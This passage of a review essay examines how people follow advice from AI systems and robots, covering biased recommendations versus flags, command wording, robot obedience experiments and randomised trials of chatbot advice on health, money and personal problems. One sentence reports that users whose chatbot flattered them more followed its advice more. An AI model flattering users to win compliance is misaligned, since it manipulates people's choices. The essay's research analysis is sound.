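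Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. Suppose a non-expert would call the police 30% of the time when the model favours medical help, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. With biased recommendations, the odds ratio for following the model was 3.82, which would raise the odds to 1.64, or a probability of 62%. With biased flags, the odds ratio was 0.99, so the probability would stay at about 30%.

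| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Unbiased recommendations | Biased recommendations | Unbiased flags | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts: model favours police | – | 2.87* | 3.82* | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Non-experts: man is African-American | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55* | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: man is Muslim | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72* | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Clinicians: model favours police | – | 2.74* | 2.82* | 1.57* | 0.87 |
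| Clinicians: man is African-American | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54* | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: man is Muslim | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49* | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Clinicians and non-experts who received biased AI recommendations were more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men than for other men, because they followed a model that treated these men differently. Neither group was detectably more likely to do so without AI. Clinicians were not obviously less affected than non-experts.

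The disparities disappeared with biased flags, apparently because people mostly ignored the flags. The difference between the two wordings is too large to be due to chance for religion, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that chance could still explain it for race, among both clinicians and non-experts.

Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. In the example above, its recommendation would raise a non-expert's probability of calling the police from 30% to 55%, but its flag would raise it only to 34%, a change that could be due to chance. Non-experts largely ignored the flags from both models, so the flags didn't help them tell a good model from a bad one. If people respond to health advice in the same way, the woman with the headache is less likely to make a needless visit after a flag than after a recommendation, but also less likely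 to make one she needs.

Clinicians followed the unbiased flags to some extent and ignored the biased ones, which may mean they were more discerning. However, they couldn't have noticed that the model would have treated another man differently, because each participant saw each emergency with only one man. Adam and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the biased model favoured calling the police more often overall and clinicians found this excessive. The experiment can't show whether the clinicians were right, because it has no correct answer for each call.

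The comparison between the wordings isn't quite fair either, because the odds ratio compares a recommendation to call the police with a recommendation to send medical help in the recommendation groups, but a flag with no flag in the flag groups. Some of the apparent effect of recommendations could therefore come from the recommendations to send medical help, which steered people away from the police. Replacing the absence of a flag with a message such as "our model found no sign of violence" would have made the flags more comparable.

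The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers recruited non-experts through social media and university email lists, and discarded 2,347 duplicate responses from them, more than four times as many as they kept. The summaries also stated race and religion outright, which may have made participants more alert to prejudice.

### Why a recommendation might have more influence than a flag

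Firm wording may convey information, since someone who reads that she should call the police might infer that the AI's prediction is more certain than if it had only flagged a risk. A recommendation might also shift responsibility, so that the decision no longer feels like her own. Or she might fear blame if she refuses and turns out to be wrong, which is one of the deterrents in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of decisions against advice. Reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, would instead make them less likely to follow firm advice.

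All of these could operate together, so an experiment that compares only a flag with a recommendation can't separate them. For each one, the table gives a further comparison that would help isolate it.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Information | State the same probability with every wording | Wording matters much less |
| Shifted responsibility | Keep decisions private and ask people whose decision it was | Firm wording still works, and people feel less like the author of the decision |
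| Fear of blame | Vary whether anyone else will learn what the AI advised | Firm wording works better when others will know |
| Reactance | Remind people that they may refuse | People follow firm advice more often |

Shifted responsibility and fear of blame are easy to confuse. *Owning Decisions* distinguishes who is to blame for a decision from whose decision it was. A manager, for example, can take the blame for an employee's decision. The paper also describes a recruiter who accepts software's suggestions without understanding which qualities the software rewards. Nobody else made the choice, but it may not reflect what she values in a candidate. A chatbot user could be in the same position even with nobody watching, for example if she accepts a savings plan that puts early retirement ahead of seeing more of her children now.

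A policy change in Kentucky closely resembles the first comparison in the table, but with judges instead of ordinary users. Judges deciding on bail already saw a risk score for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation if the score was below a cut-off. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

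The judges already had the score, so they learned little or nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, though they may have learned how much risk the authorities would accept. Albright's results are consistent with fear of blame, because a judge who has followed a recommendation has some protection from blame if the defendant commits another crime. Judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, according to Albright's slides on the study. A recommendation can therefore contribute to a racial disparity even when the algorithm gives two defendants the same score.

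Most chatbot users don't have to answer to the public, but the woman with the headache may have to explain herself to her husband if she stays at home and gets worse. If the chatbot told her to wait, she can use that as an excuse, which she couldn't do if it had only shown her a flag.

### Suggestions and commands from current chatbots

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied reactance with a much more recent model, GPT-4o. Their 158 participants imagined that they had resolved to change a habit but were about to lapse, for example by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what not to do, as in "You should not buy a new larger television," and what to do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The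 third seemed to reveal its disapproval by accident and then softened it.

Participants rated the messages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Style | Threatened my freedom | Made me angry | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Disapproval let slip | 2.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 |

The direct messages provoked more reactance than the polite ones, as the theory predicts. But participants' ratings of anger and threat to freedom were well below the middle of the scale even for the direct messages, perhaps because a chatbot was forbidding them a hypothetical burger. They also did not find any of the styles especially persuasive.

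The polite and direct messages also differed in more than their force. The polite chatbot often gave a reason or made the alternative sound attractive, while the direct one only named the two actions, so people may have found the polite messages more persuasive because they contained better arguments. Cox and colleagues measured what people said about the messages, not what they went on to eat or buy.

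Reminding people that they are free to refuse may reduce reactance more than politeness does. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual that compared a direct request, a polite request, and a direct request followed by such a reminder. People found the request with the reminder less threatening than the other two and complied with it more often. A chatbot could easily do the same by saying "See a doctor this week, but it's up to you."

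People sometimes act on advice they resent. In another study that Cox and colleagues cite, an impolite exercise robot made people work out harder than a polite one did. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI system with a dominant manner was more persuasive but less liked. If these results are typical, asking people how they feel about a forceful chatbot is a poor way to predict whether they will follow its advice.

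Rahman and colleagues' own experiment measured decisions by asking 240 participants to rank three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. The evidence supported several rankings, so no single ranking was correct. The AI matched its manner of speaking to some participants' personalities. For others, it used the same evidence but framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. The rest got both kinds of personalisation or neither.

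Matching people's personality had no reliable effect on their rankings. With the personal framing, the share of people who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). People noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more competent, more moral or more likely to be correct. The framing therefore changed what they did without a detectable change in trust.

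None of these experiments isolates the effect of changing a suggestion to a command. In their pension experiment, Choi and colleagues varied the recommended portfolio and whether it came with a rationale. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment with a travel-planning chatbot, varied how enthusiastic the chatbot sounded. There is little good evidence on the effect of how forcefully a chatbot words its advice, and the closest is still Adam and colleagues' comparison of single sentences from a model built on GPT-2.

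The missing experiment would be simple to run. A chatbot would give everyone the same advice for the same reasons, but tell some people "you could see a doctor this week", others "you should" and the rest "you must". Some of the advice would have to be right and some wrong. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports a similar comparison using software instead of people. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time and with conditional ones 64.2% of the time, and giving a reason made no difference. People may well respond differently, since they can feel pressured or insulted.

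### Obeying a robot

Most evidence about orders from machines comes from laboratory studies in which robots supervise people. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked people at the University of Manitoba to change file extensions from .jpg to .png. The session lasted up to 80 minutes, and the researchers told participants three times that they could leave at any time. If someone tried to stop, the experimenter responded with up to four prods, beginning with a polite request and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue," but let them go if they still insisted.

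The experimenter was an actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a robot 58 cm tall with a childlike voice for the others. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?*, written by two of the researchers, reports that 86% obeyed the person to the end and 46% obeyed the robot. Some people argued with the robot or proposed compromises but continued anyway, and some obeyed it despite suspecting that it was broken.

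However, the participants may not have been obeying the robot itself. A person in the next room secretly controlled it, and IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* includes a passage from the paper noting that participants may have transferred the robot's authority to a human. They had come to a university to help researchers, who had put the robot in charge. The experiment also had no group that worked without prods, so it can't show how many people would have stayed for 80 minutes anyway.

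In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) again found that about half of participants continued under a robot's direction after wanting to stop. They detected no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggested that its perceived authority may matter more.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, the Polish researchers Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) tested obedience to more serious orders with a version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger electric shocks. Twenty people took orders from a robot and 20 from a professor. Participants believed they were punishing a learner in the next room for mistakes, but the learner was an actor and received no shocks. According to Science in Poland, 18 of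 the 20 people in each group pressed all ten shock buttons. Both people who defied the robot stopped at the eighth button, and the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

This is a striking level of obedience to a robot, but the comparison with the professor is weak. With only 20 people in each group, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. Almost everyone in both groups obeyed, which also makes any difference hard to detect.

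The 90% figure also reflects the study's ethical limits. Researchers may now repeat this procedure only up to a supposed 150 volts, and some participants who pressed the tenth button in Poland might have refused an eleventh. In one of Milgram's experiments, The Psychologist recounts, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest shock level, which was far above 150 volts. The researchers in Poland also screened out anyone likely to recognise the procedure, but participants could still have assumed that a university wouldn't let them hurt someone.

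*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of participants obeyed a robot supervisor in the file-renaming task, compared with 75% for a human supervisor. The supervisor prodded participants who seemed reluctant, for example when they paused for more than ten seconds. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that people renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. It also gives average times of 82 and 23 seconds per file, but 224 files at 82 seconds each would take over five hours. A few very slow workers probably raised the average time per file, so the number of files is a better guide to how much work people did.

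Studies of AI managers have also found that people obey them less than human ones. In four experiments with 1,701 people, reported in *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found that people were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found the same reluctance when the supervisor encouraged people to behave well, which suggests that good moral judgement doesn't explain the pattern. People worried less about how an AI supervisor would judge them, and they complied more when it seemed more human. This is some of the better evidence that social pressure, and not just information, affects whether people do as they are told.

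Authority can also make a robot less persuasive. In the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, a robot helped 32 volunteers with simple tasks such as memorising sequences, and it had more influence when it had less authority. These volunteers could weigh the robot's suggestions against their own answers, whereas the people renaming files had to confront someone to leave. Authority may help keep people at a task they want to quit but provoke reactance when they are deciding what to believe.

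Someone who consults a chatbot at home can end the conversation by closing a window, with no experimenter to face and no commitment to finish. Results from supervised laboratories probably apply more to an employer's sick-leave system than to this kind of private use.

### Exact instructions and general principles

Recommendations also differ in how much thinking they leave to the person. *Algorithmic Advice* (Sinchaisri, 2026) describes two experiments that Sinchaisri and Philippe Blaettchen ran using the game in which participants planned charging stops for an electric car. Precise advice gave players a specific battery percentage to charge to. Broad advice was to charge just enough for the next stretch of road, or the next two, so players had to work out the percentage themselves.

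In the first experiment, with 102 people, precise advice produced the best results while people were receiving it. After the advice stopped, 55% of those who had received precise advice kept to the best strategy, compared with 76% of those who had received broad advice. People with broad advice had tried a wider range of charging amounts, which may have taught them more about the game.

The second experiment, with 400 people, tested how far the benefit extended. Broad advice helped people more when the researchers kept the route but changed the traffic, and with it the best plan. On a new map, the two kinds of advice led to similar results. People did not learn more when the broad advice also told them to assume the worst traffic, although this left them less to work out.

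Adding a one-sentence explanation to the advice removed the trade-off. When the advice included a reason, such as that fewer stops would save time because each stop took 30 minutes, people who had received precise advice did as well afterwards as people who had received broad advice. The explanation also made people more likely to follow both kinds of advice.

Sinchaisri concludes that people learn by working out what to do rather than by being given the reasoning. This seems to conflict with the finding that people learned just as much from exact instructions when an explanation gave them the reasoning. Perhaps people need to understand the principle, and can do so by working it out or by being told. If so, a chatbot wouldn't have to be vague to teach. It could tell someone to move £200 into savings on payday and explain that money left in a current account tends to get spent.

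Whether building skill for the future matters depends on the decision. Someone who budgets every month may gain a lot from learning to do it without help, while someone deciding whether a four-day headache needs a doctor may just need the right answer.

The amount of advice may affect learning too. In a pilot study that Sinchaisri describes, 60 students chose where to park a food truck and received advice 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. Those who received it least often followed it 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% for those who received it most often. The group that received the least advice also earned more than the group that received the most once the advice stopped. Similarly, in the experiment with self-rated financial experts, participants accepted more recommendations from an AI that sometimes gave none.

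### Making people use an algorithm

A person can also order others to use AI. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues studied sales workers at an online education company who could choose teachers for prospective students themselves or let an algorithm do it. The workers used the algorithm too little, and mainly for the prospects they thought least likely to buy. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes the resulting vicious cycle, in which the algorithm appeared to perform badly because it got the worst prospects, and this seemed to justify not using it for better ones.

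For three weeks, the company made some workers use the algorithm for every booking and others book by hand. Compulsory use raised voluntary use by 15.8 percentage points in the following month. Workers also became more willing to use the algorithm for promising prospects. Cao told CUHK Business School that the researchers had only wanted a fair measure of the algorithm's performance and did not expect a lasting change.

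Among the workers who had to use the algorithm, those whose sales rose more tended to use it more afterwards. The comparison group showed no such pattern. This suggests that the workers learned about the algorithm's performance, rather than simply getting into the habit of pressing a different button. The order changed their beliefs by making them collect evidence they would otherwise have avoided.

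Ordinary users might make the same mistake. A person who asks a chatbot about money only when she is already in trouble will mostly see bad results after its advice, and may think less of it than it deserves. But users seldom see results as quickly as a sales worker does. This company's algorithm also performed at least as well as the workers' own choices. If it had been worse, the workers should have learned to avoid it during three weeks of compulsory use.

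## Randomised trials of what happens after the conversation

Most of the experiments described so far ended when participants made a choice, so they can't show whether anyone was better off a few weeks later. In some trials, researchers have followed up with people after a conversation with a chatbot, or checked whether it led them to better decisions than their usual sources of help. Because researchers assign the chatbot at random, these trials can measure the effect of offering it, but the effect of following its advice is much harder to work out.

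### Talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The 2,302 participants were adults broadly representative of the UK population. In July 2025, each chose to discuss their health, career or relationships and answered questions to help them settle on a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

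In eight of the nine conditions, people discussed the area they had chosen. These eight covered every combination of three features: whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it had to give specific, practical advice, and whether it could see the person's details and questionnaire answers. The control group talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies or interests instead.

The researchers told all participants that the advice came from an AI system and to treat it with caution. A separate program checked each message and replaced any that looked harmful. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The trial therefore shows how people respond to mostly sensible advice on mostly modest problems, and provides little evidence about over-reliance.

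Participants answered questions about their mood, sleep, anxiety, depression, work and social life before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% completed the follow-up, and the share was similar in every condition, so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about their hobbies. The chatbot also gave advice in the hobby conversations, about 0.4 pieces per exchange. For example, someone who says she likes board games may well get a suggestion for a new one and buy it.

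The chatbots gave considerably more advice in the conversations about problems than in those about hobbies, and a person with more suggestions has more chances to follow at least one. If people follow any given suggestion 20% of the time, someone who receives four will follow at least one 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time, and someone who receives six will do so 74% of the time. A modest difference in the number of suggestions could therefore produce the whole gap, even if people take advice about their problems no more seriously than advice about their hobbies.

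Neither percentage measures reliance, because both include people who would have done the same thing anyway. In most conversations in the donation experiment, the chatbot endorsed what people were already planning to do, and GPT-4o may have done much the same here. But people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, and they probably wouldn't have thought of that advice by themselves.

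The percentages are also self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues point out that participants may have misremembered what they did, or said they had followed the advice because it seemed the right answer to give. Random assignment should make such exaggeration about equally common in both groups, so it distorts the 75.6% and the 59.5% more than the difference between them.

Of the three features, only access to people's personal details reliably changed how many people followed the advice. It raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The chatbot didn't make more suggestions when it had these details, so that can't explain the increase. Luettgau and colleagues think the advice suited people's circumstances better. This fits the stock-ranking experiment in the previous section, in which arguments framed around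 people's own circumstances had more influence.

They also suggest that the effect could be larger outside the trial, since a commercial chatbot may draw on hundreds of earlier conversations with the same person. That seems plausible, but a chatbot with that much history might also recommend more of what the person already does. More people would then follow its advice without relying on it any more than before.

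The most worrying result is that more than 60% of people reported following the AI's advice even when the stakes were high, with no clear decline as the stakes rose. To measure the stakes, the researchers had an AI system rate the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. They conclude that users don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

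The evidence for this is not very strong. The estimate suggests that people follow advice less often when the stakes are higher, but the data are compatible with either a real decline or none. The ratings also apply to the most prominent suggestion in the conversation, and a person who said she had followed the advice might have meant a smaller one. For example, someone whose chatbot recommended a change of career might have meant that she had updated her CV. And if the advice was good, following it was not a mistake, even when the stakes were high.

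The severity of the problem was more clearly related to whether people followed the advice. They were most likely to follow it for problems of middling severity and least likely for problems they rated as very severe, though 62% still did. Perhaps minor problems aren't worth the effort and severe ones are hard to do anything about in three weeks. People also followed advice about health (73.0%) more often than advice about relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers must have counted people differently when they sorted conversations by topic.

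People's intention to follow the advice, measured straight after the conversation, was the best predictor of whether they followed it. Once the analysis included intention, their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. Those opinions may still matter. If people form an intention because they believe the advice is good, as in the model that Lee and See borrowed from psychology, an analysis that holds intention constant will hide the belief's influence.

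Younger people, religious people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice. So were people whose chatbot had flattered them more, though the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis and did not vary the flattery themselves. People eager for approval may both draw more compliments from a chatbot and follow its advice more readily.

### Whether people felt better afterwards

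The researchers combined the questionnaires into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby, relative to where each group had started. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so the offer of personal advice had no detectable lasting effect.

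The early difference in well-being is relative to people who had just spent 20 minutes on something they enjoy and felt better for it. The paper's abstract describes this difference as personal advice temporarily reducing well-being, but few people would expect a conversation about a bad back or a failing relationship to be as pleasant.

The choice of comparison group matters even more for the later result. Both groups had returned to roughly their original level of well-being by the follow-up, but everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so nobody knows how people would have felt without one. The conversations also differed in both topic and advice, so people might have gained from the advice and lost about as much from dwelling on the problem.

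One 20-minute conversation is also unlikely to change a broad measure of well-being for weeks. Good advice about a bad back might ease the pain but barely change a score that also covers work, sleep and friendships. Career advice might take a year to help.

An average can also hide harm to a few people, so the researchers looked at short screening tests for depression and anxiety. About 6–8% of people in each condition got noticeably worse between the first session and the follow-up, and the rates were very similar whether people had discussed problems or hobbies. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary users, but we can infer little from it about people in a crisis or people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

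People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. But the gap was at least as large, at 0.17, among people who had talked about hobbies. Followers also gave the advice more credit for making them feel better, by about one point on a five-point scale in both groups.

Luettgau and colleagues warn that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The timing also gives reason to doubt that following the advice made people feel better, because followers were already ahead of non-followers straight after the conversation, before they could have acted on any advice. The gap at that point was 0.05 among people with personal advice and 0.13 among people who had discussed hobbies, which was about three-quarters of the hobby group's eventual gap. Perhaps people who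 enjoyed the conversation left in a better mood and were also more inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions, or to report that they had.

Comparing the two groups can't show whether following the advice helped. If it caused the whole gap between followers and non-followers in each group, the average gain would be 0.756 × 0.11 = 0.083 for people with personal advice and 0.595 × 0.17 = 0.101 for people who had discussed hobbies. People with personal advice would then end up 0.018 behind, close to the 0.02 that the researchers found. If following the advice did nothing, and the conversations had no other lasting effects, the two groups would end up level, which also fits the data well.

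Random access to personal details may not give a reliable estimate of the effect of following the advice, even though it changed how many people followed it, as the formula requires. Access raised following by 4.1 percentage points and well-being at the follow-up by 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.041 gives an effect of about 1.2, which is eleven times the gap in well-being between followers and non-followers.

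An effect that large is hard to believe, and the formula probably doesn't apply. A chatbot that knows someone's circumstances may give better advice to people who would have followed its advice anyway, or may be more pleasant to talk to. Either would raise well-being without persuading more people to follow the advice, and the formula would assign the whole gain to the few who were persuaded. Even with access to personal details, the chatbot left people no better off at the follow-up than a conversation about hobbies did.

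### How medical advice gets lost

Doctors can often agree on what someone with particular symptoms should do, which makes medical decisions easier to score against a right answer than well-being. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used this agreement to test whether chatbots help people make better medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

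The 1,298 participants, all living in the UK, each played the patient in one or two scenarios. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant searching the internet or relying on what they already knew. Everyone then chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered.

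The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, without a person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
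| User chooses the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the best course of action. Across all groups, about 43% of choices were right, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

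So offering people a chatbot instead of their usual sources had almost no effect on their decisions and worsened their understanding of what might be wrong. A comparison with people who had no help at all might have looked more favourable to the chatbots, since search engines also give access to a great deal of medical information.

The table shows roughly where the advice was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone but 69% of the time in conversation. Fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points when the models had to work through a conversation, and by at least another 34 between the chatbot's reply and the user's answer.

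Part of the early loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the opening message left out information the model needed in 16 of them. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Other replies focused on a minor detail in the user's message, or added wrong suggestions to an initially correct answer.

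The larger loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. People seem to have used its suggestions without being able to tell which ones mattered, rather than distrusting it. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

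In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, the chatbot gave a single answer, and people followed it nearly every time it was right. Medical users may be just as willing to accept advice but have more trouble picking out the right answer from several possibilities. More trust wouldn't help them much, because even someone who trusts a chatbot completely has to choose when it offers meningitis, migraine and stress as explanations for the same headache.

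People had less room to improve at choosing an action, because the models chose the best one only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario. If people had copied those choices, their accuracy would have risen from about 43% to 56%. The advice they received was probably worse, since many of them had left out part of the scenario.

Standard tests of the models did not predict these problems. On exam questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of its users reached the right answer. Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models playing the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for people. How well they did on a scenario was at most weakly related to how well people did on it.

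The trial has two important limitations because its participants were acting out a written scenario. They could leave out a symptom because they had skimmed the text, which is less likely with a pain they can feel. But a real patient might be frightened and describe their symptoms less clearly.

The models are also old, as the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and current models are far more capable. But these three could already name a relevant condition nearly every time when given the full facts, so more medical knowledge would not have solved the main problem. A newer model would help more if it asked for missing details and made its most important advice hard to overlook. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better scores on medical benchmarks will lead to better results with real users. The Sichuan hospital trial, which used a more recent chatbot,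 shows that access can change the care real patients receive, although its figures on tests and prescriptions don't show whether those changes were right.

### Advice about inflation and actual spending

The UK trial relied on asking people whether they had followed the advice, while *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) looked at what people spent. The study starts from an old puzzle in economics. People who expect higher inflation should change their behaviour, for instance by buying a car before its price goes up, but they don't change it much. Gorodnichenko and Heil suspected that many people don't know what their expectations imply for their own budget.

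Researchers recruited about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read about past inflation. Another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Afterwards, everyone reported what inflation they expected and how much they planned to spend.

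With all four combinations, the researchers can test whether a conversation changes how people act on a belief, separately from whether it changes the belief. In a made-up example, the information raises expected inflation by 1 percentage point whether or not people talk to the assistant. Without a conversation, the information raises planned spending by 1%, because people want to buy before prices rise. With a conversation, it lowers planned spending by 0.5%, so the conversation has reversed how people respond to the same rise in expected inflation.

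People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice, given in a five-minute conversation, changed how people's expectations affected both their planned spending and their actual spending outside the survey.

This is better evidence of reliance than the 75.6% in the UK trial. The assistant's advice mostly pointed in one direction, so the researchers could look for its influence by comparing the spending of randomly chosen groups, without asking people whether they had followed it. As in the pension experiment, people who would have made the change anyway don't inflate the result.

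The conversation left people about as uncertain about inflation as before, and did little to change their explanations of it or their understanding of economic ideas. This suggests that the assistant changed what people did mainly by giving them something to do, rather than by teaching them economics or changing how they thought about inflation in general. But the conversation could still have made people worry about money, and worried people may spend less whatever the advice was.

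As in the Sichuan hospital trial, the effect of following a particular recommendation would be harder to isolate, because one person might cut back by cancelling a subscription and another by delaying a car purchase.

A change in spending also isn't necessarily an improvement. Cutting back is probably wise for someone with credit card debt, but someone with plenty of savings who needs a new boiler might have a cold winter and pay more for it the following year. If an assistant gives nearly everyone the same advice, that advice will be wrong for some of them, even if most are better off.

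### An earlier trial with Kenyan businesses

When GPT-4 was new, researchers tested how AI advice affected the livelihoods of 640 small business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners a GPT-4 assistant through WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. Over the following months, the assistant had no detectable effect on the average business. But owners who had been doing well before the trial seemed to gain from the assistant, while those who had been struggling did worse.

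An average effect of zero could mean that nobody acted on the advice, or that it helped some people about as much as it hurt others, which would call for a very different response. The researchers considered whether advice might fail to help because owners lack the judgement or resources to pick out the useful suggestions and carry them out. A struggling shopkeeper who gets five ideas for attracting customers, for example, may not know which of them will cost her more than it brings in. People had much the same trouble with the medical chatbots.

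The trial is mainly of historical interest as a test of what AI can do, because current systems are much better than GPT-4. Its design is still unusually good, because the owners could ask for help whenever they needed it over several months and the outcome was something they cared about.

### Outcomes and comparison groups

| Trial | Comparison group | Outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
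| Luettgau and colleagues | Conversation about hobbies with the same model | Reported following, well-being | Well-being straight after, both 2–3 weeks later |
| Bean and colleagues | Internet search or any other usual method | Conditions named and action chosen in a scenario | Straight after |
| Gorodnichenko and Heil | No conversation | Planned and actual spending | Plans straight after, spending later |
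| Kenyan businesses | Standard business guide | Business performance | Over several months |

The spending trial found an effect, while the other three found no benefit on average. Only the spending trial compared a conversation with none. The other three compared a chatbot with something that could also be useful, which is a harder test. Spending is also a behaviour, and it is easier to change what people do than to make them better off. These results therefore don't show that AI advice works for money but not for health or happiness.

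Bean and colleagues used the right comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or search the internet. None of the medical and personal advice trials included a group that got no help, which would be the best comparison for someone who would otherwise ask nobody.

None of the trials was designed to measure the effect of following advice, and a practical reason is the number of people this would require. Suppose an action improves some outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, a small but worthwhile effect. If everyone in one group took the action and nobody in the other did, a trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Suppose instead that advice raises the share of people who take the action from 40% to 60%, as in the earlier savings example. The difference between the groups would then be only a fifth as large, or 0.04 standard deviations.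 Detecting a difference one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people, because the required number grows with the square of the reduction. The trial would therefore need nearly 10,000 people per group.

Researchers could recruit fewer people if they tested advice that hardly anyone follows unprompted but many would follow if a chatbot recommended it. They could also measure an outcome that closely follows the action, as in the spending trial. Neither approach helps much with retirement savings, where the outcome may be 40 years away.

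For such cases, a simulation can give a partial answer. In *AI Financial Advice*, researchers asked a representative sample of people to write requests for advice on spending and investing, sent these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen over a lifetime if people followed the replies. In the simulation, more people held diversified share funds, and people moved out of shares as they got older and kept larger emergency savings. These changes are close to what standard economic theory recommends.

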